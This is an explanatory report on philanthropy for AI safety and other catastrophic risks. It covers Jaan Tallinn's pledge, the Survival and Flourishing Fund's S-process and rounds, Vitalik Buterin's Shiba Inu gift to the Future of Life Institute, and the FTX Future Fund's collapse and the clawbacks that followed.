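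In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn publicly committed to making donations every year from 2020 to 2024. Each year he would give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. The formula was cautious, since he could have met the pledge by selling 20,000 ether even at that price. A crash would also have cut the amount he owed.

Ether's price rose instead, and its low for 2021 was $718.11, so Tallinn owed $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) reports that he gave $22 million. He counted only grants to final recipients, though he noted that $1.9 million of the total had gone to organisations that might pass it on. He would have met the pledge without that money. In 2024 the low was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and he gave $51 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

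The pledge then ended. Tallinn wrote that his giving would continue, but when a reader asked about his long-term plan, he said he had none. He was unsure how soon AI would transform the world, and said that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, he wouldn't know what to spend it on. His grantees now depend on his intentions, without the minimum the pledge had guaranteed.

### How the S-process works

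In the S-process, short for "simulation process", evaluators called "Recommenders" estimate how valuable the next dollar given to each applicant would be at every level of funding. Most grant committees instead ask how much each applicant should get. An applicant's first $50,000 might pay a researcher's salary, while the tenth $50,000 might go unspent. Each Recommender draws a curve for each applicant by entering the value of the first dollar and the total at which more money would be useless. Software then allocates a budget in small slices, giving each slice to the applicant whose next dollar the Recommender values most.

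The evaluators read one another's notes, argue and revise their curves. The funder follows the discussion and draws his own curves, which show how much he values the next dollar each evaluator directs. The software uses both sets of curves to allocate the budget. In the 2025 round the funder could also adjust the final amounts, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

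Suppose a funder has $200,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, who are considering a new laboratory with an unusual idea and an established policy institute. The table shows how each evaluator scores the first dollar given to each organization.

| Evaluator | Laboratory | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 |

Every score falls in a straight line as the applicant's funding grows, reaching zero at $200,000 from all sources. The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, so each directs $100,000. Ben gives his $100,000 to the institute. Ana gives her $100,000 to the laboratory, because she would still score its next dollar at 4 after that gift, while Ben's money has lowered her score for the institute to 2.

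Then they talk, and Ben persuades Ana that the laboratory can't use more than $100,000 this year, so she redraws her curve for it to reach zero at that amount. She now gives the laboratory $80,000 and the institute her remaining $20,000, at which point she scores the next dollar to either one at 1.6. In total, the laboratory gets $80,000 and the institute $120,000.

The funder has read all this and found Ben more convincing. He redraws his own curves so that Ben directs $150,000 and Ana $50,000. Ana gives her whole share to the laboratory, and the final grants are $50,000 and $150,000.

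### Champions and their mistakes

The laboratory got $50,000 even though Ben thought it was worthless. A committee that needed both votes would have given it nothing. The fund designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody would accept, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*.

The 2025 results show the same pattern. Twelve evaluators were split into three tracks. The main track had six people, and two others had three each, one for projects that protect freedom and one for projects that spread AI's benefits fairly. About a third of the 88 grants got all their money from a single track. MIRI got $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from the freedom track. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was an evaluator that year, but he was on the main track, which gave MIRI $46,000.

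The funder's preferences matter as much as those of a grant's champions. The fund had estimated that the two smaller tracks, freedom and fairness, would each direct $2 million to $4 million. Each had three evaluators, but the freedom track directed $14.0 million and the fairness track $1.8 million.

Relying on champions is risky. Ana may see promise in the laboratory that everyone else has missed, but she may also have missed a flaw that they noticed. If twelve people judge an applicant, the most enthusiastic has probably overestimated it. For most research the worst result is wasted money, but one person's enthusiasm is a poor safeguard against funding a political campaign that damages a cause other groups are working for.

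The fund partly offsets this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an artificial evaluator that averages everyone's curves. In the example, it would score the laboratory's first dollar at 4 and the institute's at 6. This evaluator directed $3.6 million in 2025 and $10.4 million in 2026, about a sixth of the 2026 money.

Other weaknesses come from using temporary evaluators. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, an evaluator from the 2026 round wrote that an ordinary foundation can assign someone to follow a grantee for years, make a grant conditional on a change of plan, or keep a sensitive grant private. An S-process evaluator, who serves for a few months, can't credibly promise a group anything about next year. A commenter added that foundations can decide a project ought to exist and look for people to do it.

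A reply to the post pointed out that three to six evaluators usually return each year and that the company's staff stay on. The published lists support this, since Zvi Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson all evaluated in 2025 and also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). But the objection about promises stands, because returning evaluators still don't know how much influence the funder will give them next time.

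Evaluators also have a reason to recommend what the funder wants, since he decides how much money they direct. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the software, answers that foundation staff have the same incentive and also protect one another's reputations. Evaluators who compete for the funder's trust have more reason to point out each other's errors. This seems right as long as the funder reads the criticism.

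### Speculation grants

A full round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group about to run out of money. The fund's 40 or so regranters, whom it calls speculators, make faster grants, and most recipients get the money within a month. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson received $200,000 to distribute when he joined the new programme, as he announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022). The speculators' combined budget has since grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

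A speculation grant works as an advance. If a group gets $50,000 and the round's evaluators later recommend $200,000, it receives another $150,000. If they recommend less than the advance, the group keeps the difference. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had received $433,911 before the 2025 evaluators recommended $289,000. Such overruns totaled $590,000 that year.

Speculators also largely control which applications enter a round, because only a speculation grant guarantees eligibility. Evaluators can add an application themselves but rarely do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant.

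### Totals and the split by threat

The table compares the amounts the fund told applicants to expect from its rounds with the amounts it distributed. The figures up to 2024 come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Year | Expected | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
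| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026, main round | $14–28 million | $63.6 million (planned) |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded. The fund's homepage lists $41 million for 2024, about $17 million more than its grant rounds total. Much of the difference probably came from a committee the fund set up that year to make grants without taking applications. If so, groups could not apply for a large part of the 2024 money.

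In every year except 2021, the fund reached or exceeded the top of its estimate. This benefits the groups that win grants, but it makes planning hard for everyone, and some groups may not have applied because they thought less money was available.

Of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which pay out only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. MIRI had to find other donors to collect $1.39 million of its $1.61 million. Applicants who accepted such terms got a boost in the algorithm. Tallinn called this an experiment to make groups fundraise more widely, since competition for his money had become "ridiculously contested". The fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for donors who wanted to add to what he gave.

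Most of the money goes to AI. In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outsider sorted the 2025 recipients by reading their websites and averaged a low and a high estimate for each subject. About $29.4 million (86%) went to AI and $2.6 million (7%) to biosecurity. A mixed category that included forecasting, fertility and longevity research got $2.1 million. All other catastrophic risks together got $161,000, less than 0.5%.

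Biosecurity funding also went mostly to one charity. SecureBio got almost 90% of the estimated total because it is the receiving charity for both its own $754,000 grant and the $1.5 million grant to SecureDNA, which checks orders for made-to-order DNA. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people could eat after a nuclear winter, got $30,000, which was $10,000 less than its speculation grant.

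The post's writer had the impression that the fund used to give more to nuclear risk and general disaster preparedness, but had not analysed earlier years as closely. Part of the shift occurred because many recipients had themselves moved into AI.

### The 2026 round

The fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, joined Tallinn as a second funder. Jed McCaleb, an early donor to MIRI, had joined Tallinn in 2021, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), although Manifund calls the 2026 round the first with more than one funder. Moskovitz's $29.03 million accounts for all the growth since 2025, because Tallinn's share of $34.10 million was slightly smaller than the year before.

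The fund had again expected the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but that track directed $31.2 million, more than twice the main track's $13.5 million. The fairness track directed $8.0 million.

Proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200, and the process handled the increase poorly. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), the evaluator who had compared the S-process with a foundation wrote that the fund had promised the work would take 30 hours, but it took much more. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, about 20 seconds each, and score them for interest. The software had many bugs and sometimes deleted notes. Because most applications were very long, the evaluator read none in full, and many colleagues used AI summaries.

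Some of the problems could have affected the grants. One evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than about $1.7 million, and the evaluator redrew some of them after the post's writer objected. The writer also thought evaluators gave too little attention to Good Ventures. If Good Ventures would have covered a group's whole budget anyway, a grant from SFF may only save Good Ventures money.

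A second evaluator from the round agreed with the criticism but suggested that the $1.7 million ceiling had made more sense in context. The fund replied that its staff had found one note that reverted to an earlier version and three that were cut short, and that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals. It also defended the long application form, saying that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. These corrections concern details, and the fund admitted that its software often fell short. The critic still guessed that the fund achieves over half of what a better system could with the same money, and found the concept attractive.

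The fund also tried to limit how much went to advocacy. Survival and Flourishing Corp says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the round had created "confusion and uncertainty", "backlash from some Evaluators" and "delays in grant decisions". Some applications that evaluators had recommended never went forward.

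The company asked a panel of nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 disputed grant proposals and respond positively, negatively or not at all. Their opinions are not binding, although the company had earlier said the panel could approve or veto grants. Only four members have been named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI were on the fund's 2025 grant list, so some panel members may have been judging groups that compete with them for the same money.

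The funders can still change their minds after the fund makes a recommendation. The fund recommended $258,000 for the researcher John Wentworth's work, but a year later, in October, it withdrew the recommendation and said the funders would not pay the remainder. By mid-October, revisions had reduced the round's published total by about $1.4 million.

Tallinn also agreed to fund three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each. The fund promised recommendations by the end of November 2026 and had published none as of November 1. Most of this work has little to do with extinction, but the fund chose the themes partly to reach groups it had not funded before.

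Another new offer is a prize of $5 million to $20 million for leading AI companies that start inspecting one another's security under independent supervision. Unlike the New Shape Prize, it rewards something the sponsor can check. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of the money.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a version of the S-process to other donors. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves or bring their own advisers.

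The main addition is a rule for sharing costs. Suppose two funders with equal budgets both like a project, but one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If one had three times the other's budget, that funder would pay three-quarters of the shared part. Without such a rule, each funder has a reason to wait for the other to pay. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz concedes that funders could still game the system somewhat, but thinks the others would notice.

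Lightcone Commons also differs from SFF in that no funder or evaluator can block another's grant. It pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so someone whose recommendations attract $10 million earns $200,000. This rewards careful work if funders judge that work well, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading funders to give more. Habryka is an evaluator, and SFF recommended $1.3 million for his organisation in 2025.

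Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Together they would have supplied roughly 60% of the money on Habryka's first list of funders. Two anonymous donors would have supplied at least $5 million more. By November 2026, the expected total had grown to about $45 million. Lightcone Commons had not yet published the results, but Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, had announced that it would receive $275,000.

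## Cryptocurrency gifts

Several donors to this field have held large fortunes in cryptocurrency, digital money that a network of computers tracks without a central bank. One is Jaan Tallinn, who tied his yearly pledge to the price of ether. The FTX Future Fund also spent money from this industry. The largest single gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the network whose currency is ether. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had run Elon Musk's grant competition, tokens worth about $665 million on paper. He expected FLI to get no more than $25 million for them.

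### Why coin holders knew about the field

Some pioneers of digital money belonged to the same small online circles as the first existential-risk researchers. In the 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Wei Dai and Hal Finney all wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Bitcoin's inventor cited Dai's design for digital cash, and Finney received the first Bitcoin payment. Both later wrote on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started. People who read such forums were more likely than most to hear about the dangers of AI, and about Bitcoin while it was nearly worthless.

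Cryptocurrency gains could be enormous and sudden. Someone who bought $1,000 of ether at $1 a coin in 2015 could have sold it for about $4 million in May 2021. As with shares, an American who gives coins to a charity avoids tax on the gain, and the tax break matters more when almost all of the price is gain. By donating the coins, an American investor in this example would avoid about $800,000 in tax. These rules probably mattered little to Buterin, who isn't American.

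### The Shiba Inu gift

Shiba Inu is a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency started more or less as a joke. Its anonymous founder, using the name Ryoshi, created it in August 2020 and said he gave Buterin half of all the tokens, according to Fortune (2021). Ryoshi wrote that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell.

Buterin had not asked for the tokens. He says the coin's creators sent them so they could advertise that he owned half the supply, as Malwa (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*. Anyone can send tokens to a public address without the owner's consent, and promoters of other dog-themed coins had also sent him tokens. At their peak, his unwanted holdings had a paper value of about $13 billion, according to *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto*, a post on the Effective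 Altruism Forum.

Buterin wanted to get rid of the tokens before the bubble burst. He had to add two 78-digit numbers to access them. One was on a piece of paper in his backpack and the other was in his closet in Canada, so he phoned his stepmother and asked her to read it out. He then sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He divided a large block of Shiba Inu between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid-19 epidemic. He destroyed most of what remained, about 410 trillion tokens, by sending them to an address nobody can open.

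A few days earlier, members of an effective altruism group on Facebook had discussed how to reach Buterin. Greg Colbourn suggested asking him to cash out about a billion dollars for the movement's causes. Another member warned that asking in public would alert traders to a possible huge sale. A third tried to reach Buterin through his father. Colbourn wasn't sure the group could claim any credit, and it probably deserves little, since Buterin had already given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017.

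### Turning tokens into dollars

Shiba Inu's price fell 33% after Buterin's donation to India, cutting the total paper value of the tokens by nearly $4 billion. Fortune reports that the donation was about a tenth of the available supply. Akita Inu, another coin he gave away, fell 44%. Traders presumably expected the charities to sell the coins.

A token's quoted price comes from recent trades, which may be small, and a large sale pushes it down. Many people traded Shiba Inu through automated pools, where this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and $1 million, so a token costs $1. The software keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a seller puts in another 1 million tokens, the number of tokens doubles, so the number of dollars must halve. Ignoring fees, she receives $500,000, and the price drops to 25 cents.

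| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Seller receives | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $91,000 | $0.83 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $0.25 |
| 9 million | $9 million | $900,000 | $0.01 |

She can't take out more than the $1 million in the pool, however many tokens she sells. She may get more by selling slowly while new buyers bring in more dollars, but the price could collapse while she waits.

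Buterin had this problem in mind when he guessed that FLI would raise $10 million to $25 million, but it raised far more. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, shows $670.5 million in contributions for 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* attributes $665.8 million of that to Buterin. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold that year. It had owned only $2.4 million before the gift, so nearly all of the loss must have come from his tokens. Subtracting the loss from his gift leaves about $542 million, or 81% of the paper value. Buterin puts the proceeds at roughly $500 million. Timing probably helped, because large exchanges began to list Shiba Inu in May 2021 and brought in many new buyers.

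### Where the money went

FLI had spent $468,809 in 2020. At that rate, $500 million would have covered its costs for more than a thousand years. The next table combines the tax filings with FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Contributions received | Total spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
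| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

Nearly all the money left the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2022. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* puts that year's investment loss at $150.8 million. Including the loss on the original sale, falling prices had reduced the gift's value by about $274 million, or 41% of its paper value. FLI also granted $372.7 million to charities in 2022, which would have made it one of the largest funders in the field if the money had gone to outside researchers.

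At least half of it went to organisations that FLI was setting up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a database page drawn from tax filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but 2022 is the only year up to 2024 in which FLI gave away that much. The list covers only $207 million of the roughly $389 million that FLI granted between 2022 and 2024, which may be because the database is incomplete.

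The Lightcone Foundation, led by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, now works as FLI's endowment. It is separate from Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. The foundation gave FLI $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists the foundation's assets as $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. At the 2025 rate, those assets would last less than four years without investment gains, even if FLI were the only recipient.

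The Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded, has received about $16 million from FLI and Lightcone together. Lightcone has also given about $21 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, which makes the final recipients harder to trace. FLI's grants to outside groups have been much smaller, including about $620,000 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war and $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk.

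According to Manifund, FLI's website lists eight grants for 2025, totaling $7.08 million. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment got $2.3 million, an association for safe and ethical AI $1.95 million, and the media company HITRECORD $1 million. That is about 1% of the windfall's paper value for all eight grants, and about 2% of what Open Philanthropy and its successor committed to AI safety that year.

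FLI's 2025 grants are much higher in its audited accounts, at $26.7 million, but the accounts don't list the recipients. Some of the other $19.6 million may have gone to related organisations, or FLI may not have published those grants yet. On the higher figure, FLI gave away about 5% of what it originally got for the tokens, close to what a private foundation with that much money would have to pay out in a year.

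### Buterin's objections

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from how FLI was using his gift. He said FLI had shown him a plan in 2021 that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He said FLI had since made "cultural and political action" its main method. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public.

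FLI's accounts support Buterin's claim that it changed its methods. Its spending on marketing and communications rose from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025, when it spent more on them than on payroll. Buterin describes FLI's reasoning as being that AI is advancing so fast that somebody has to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets.

Buterin's other objections are about policy. FLI wants AI models and DNA-making machines to refuse dangerous requests, but he thinks people will find ways around such safeguards. In his post, which Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes, he warned that relying on them could lead to a ban on open-source AI and then to support for one "good-guy" company that dominates the world. He also expects governments to exempt security agencies from any restrictions, although those agencies are sometimes the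 source of the danger.

Buterin's point about exemptions is strong. His warning about a dominant company applies less to FLI, because FLI takes no money from AI companies and has researched ways to keep AI from concentrating power. He welcomed that research and praised a declaration FLI supports, which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Vitalik Buterin's gift as unconditional and states that he has no formal or informal role in decisions. If he disagrees with how FLI uses the money, he can do little except complain. He might have thought conditions were unnecessary because he expected FLI to raise at most $25 million from the gift.

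### MIRI's release schedule

On 13 May 2021 MIRI announced the largest gift in its history, $15.6 million in a cryptocurrency called Maker, from an anonymous supporter who had given it about $1 million in ether in 2017. The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025.

A schedule like this keeps a small institute from hiring too many people at once and then running out of money. But it would be a poor choice for a donor who thought the decisive years for AI might come before 2025. The schedule also limits only spending, so a charity still has to decide when to sell the coins. Maker lost about 90% of its value by the end of 2022, and an institute that had kept its coins would have had little left to spend.

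Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ether in the same week. He had already given it about $764,000 in ether in December 2017. MIRI valued the new gift at $4.4 million, or about $4,170 a coin. Fortune's figures for another of his gifts work out to about $3,600 a coin, so even ether, which is far more widely traded than Shiba Inu, could lose 14% of its value around the time of a donation.

MIRI held no public fundraiser for six years. It returned to the public for money in December 2025, as the schedule ended.

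### Jed McCaleb and the Navigation Fund

Jed McCaleb, another early donor to MIRI, co-founded the company Ripple and left in 2013 with a claim to about 9 billion units of its currency, XRP. He and Ripple agreed to limit how much he could sell at a time, because a sudden sale could have crashed the price. He finished selling in July 2022, after about eight years, and made roughly $3 billion by outside estimates.

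McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, planned to give $20 million a year in AI safety grants, but Manifund thinks the grants never materialised. The $20 million would have been about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's listed total of $41 million for 2024. It would have cost less than 1% of McCaleb's estimated proceeds each year, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. He does support some AI safety work through Astera, a research institute he also founded, which mainly backs Simplex, a small group in the field. An institute that had budgeted for the $20 million would have had no claim to any of it.

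### New funders with few outside checks

Buterin's gift made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. FLI could campaign for restrictions on AI without asking another funder, and it refuses money from governments as well as AI companies. But FLI has not become a second place for most researchers to apply for funding. According to its grants page, it doesn't accept unsolicited requests, apart from one programme for people who make online content about AI, and it has paused its fellowships for doctoral students.

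The money also came all at once. After the $670.5 million of 2021, FLI received $21,898 in contributions in 2022. Donors other than Lightcone gave about $625,000 in 2023, $87,000 in 2024 and $37,000 in 2025. FLI therefore hardly needs to persuade donors that its plans are sensible, as a charity that raises its budget every year must.

Lightcone could scrutinize FLI instead, but FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. Lightcone's president and treasurer are related, according to its 2022 tax return on the website Siviq. Lightcone files as a public charity, so the 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to it. Outsiders can at least read FLI's accounts in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

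FLI is not fully independent of the field's other funders either. Tallinn is one of its five directors, so he has a vote on how it uses Buterin's gift, in addition to deciding how to use his own money.

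## The FTX Future Fund

Nine months after Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, the field gained another funder with a cryptocurrency fortune, this one with a staff and a plan for giving the money away. On 28 February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Even the lower figure was more than five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in 2022.

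Most of the fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also gave large sums. At 20, Bankman-Fried decided to "earn to give", or make as much money as he could in order to donate it. By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. In November its staff resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

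### How so few people gave so much

The fund started with four people: Nick Beckstead (formerly of Open Philanthropy), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill. Avital Balwit joined within a few months. Even counting her, the team committed about $26 million per person in under four months, more than Coefficient Giving's AI teams expect to commit per person in all of 2026. It had no programme officers for particular subjects, so it relied on outsiders to find projects.

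The fund began with an open call. Staff published a list of projects they wanted to exist and gave anyone three weeks to apply. The fund accepted 69 of the more than 1,700 applications (4%), for about $26 million, and most applicants had an answer within about two weeks. Beckstead's team had hoped to attract technology founders new to the field, but most of the good proposals came from people already in it. A reader of the fund's progress report pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. The call also took twice as much staff time as expected, and the team had no plans to repeat it soon.

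The staff preferred regranting. They gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, from a total of over $100 million. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Approval took less than a day, so Leach could accept before a law firm's offer expired.

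The fund paid regrantors partly according to how much they gave, which rewarded spending as well as judgement. It also kept their names private. Defenders of the secrecy said applicants would otherwise have pestered regrantors or designed projects to suit their tastes. But it made it harder for outsiders to notice if regrantors favoured their friends.

Regranting accounts for less of the fund's speed than one would expect from the number of regrantors. In its June report, the FTX Future Fund said that more than half of them had not yet made a grant. The others made 168 of the 262 grants, but these came to only $31 million. The staff gave $73 million through 25 grants and investments they found themselves. They had expected that other funders would have paid for the best of these anyway, and said experience had confirmed this.

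### More for biosecurity than for AI

The June report divided the money as follows.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Other | 17 | $16 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million |
| Epistemic institutions (forecasting, for example) | 21 | $8 million |
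| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3 million |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2 million |
| Research that can help the fund improve | 4 | $1 million |
| Space governance | 7 | Under $1 million |

Biosecurity and recovery got 23% of the money and AI 15%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, gives most of its money to AI. A third of the Future Fund's biosecurity total was one $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19. Smaller sums went to better protective equipment, research on killing viruses with electromagnetic radiation, and SecureBio, which received $1.2 million to hire staff to work on DNA screening and early warning of outbreaks.

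Nuclear war is not a separate category. The largest grant in the "other" category was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which planned to spend it on nuclear weapons policy, academic research on global priorities and other long-term causes. A regrantor gave $25,000 to J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear expert, to write and answer forecasting questions about nuclear war. None of the report's example grants were for work on asteroids or volcanoes.

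The largest category was effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, got about $14 million. Money for recruiting people into the field can increase the number of researchers for years, but those researchers will also need funding for their salaries.

### The collapse reaches grantees

Bankman-Fried and his inner circle took billions of dollars in customer deposits that FTX was supposed to look after and used them to pay for risky bets and hundreds of investments, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order* in a later case. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, the exchange couldn't pay. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

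The fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and that many of the fund's commitments would probably go unpaid. Grantees with binding agreements could claim the missing money in bankruptcy court, but only as unsecured creditors, and nobody knew whether anything would be left for them.

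Some grantees had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not sent. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that provided legal and financial services to about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, Longview and BlueDot Impact. Zach Robinson, chief executive of the American charity, admits in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that some of these projects did this in 2022. In effect, they were using Effective Ventures' general funds, which nobody had allocated to them.

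By June the Future Fund had announced about $30 million for three of these projects: Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Non-Trivial, which helps students choose careers. But Effective Ventures received only $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in all of 2022, including money for its other projects. At least $3 million of the announced grants seems never to have arrived, unless some of it went through another organisation.

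Effective Ventures had also counted on receiving millions more in later years. It now had to plan without that income and prepare in case FTX's creditors demanded back the money it had already received.

### Why the law can reach innocent recipients

Suppose a failing company has $60 left and owes its customers $100. If it gives $20 to a charity, the customers get $40 instead of $60, although they never agreed to the gift. Bankruptcy law lets the people who manage the failed company's remaining assets, known as the estate, try to reverse such payments and share the money among the creditors, even though the charity may have done nothing wrong.

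Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the two main kinds of clawback in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, in this case from about mid-August 2022. It is meant to stop a troubled company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest. A fraudulent-conveyance claim can go back two years. The estate can bring one if the company meant to keep the money from its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return.

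A shop that sells a desk to an insolvent company at a fair price has a good defence against having to return the money, because the estate can sell the desk. A charity that spends a grant from the company on pandemic research may do much more good than the shop, but it leaves the estate with nothing to sell. Congress has protected some gifts that individuals make before going bankrupt, but not gifts from companies or gifts by donors who intended to defraud their creditors.

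The rule is harsh on small charities, which can't audit their donors and may have already spent the money on salaries. But if they were exempt, an owner who saw bankruptcy coming could give everything to his favourite causes and leave the customers with nothing.

At first, lawyers disagreed about the risk to grantees. The managing counsel thought the estate would probably ask for recent payments back, while another person in the discussion had understood from lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to the fund's grantees. Both could be right, since the estate could easily demand the money whether or not it would win in court.

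The law also lets the estate recover a payment only from the organisation that first received it or from somebody who benefited from it. In a case about an $11.5 million investment in a small bank's holding company, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware dismissed claims against the holding company's owner because the estate hadn't shown that he personally gained anything. By the same reasoning, a charity's director should not have to repay a grant merely because she was in charge.

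### Settlements, demands and a lawsuit

FTX soon offered a way to return money voluntarily. Open Philanthropy's lawyers advised grantees in *Process for returning FTX funds announced* to first get a written release from further claims. Otherwise, someone who returned a grant out of conscience might have to pay again.

In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), leaving about $22.5 million from the American charity. The British charity had set aside its remaining FTX money soon after the collapse, and it asked the National Crime Agency for clearance before dealing with funds that might be the proceeds of crime. Some of the settlement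 came from other donors, who knew about this use of their money and supported it.

An independent examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court reported on the estate's wider effort to recover donations in May 2024. According to the passage quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, FTX companies had made over 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. If that total includes the money from Effective Ventures, Effective Ventures supplied 38% of it. The estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest weren't worth the cost of recovering. Even so, many people with grants of under $50,000 received demands for repayment.

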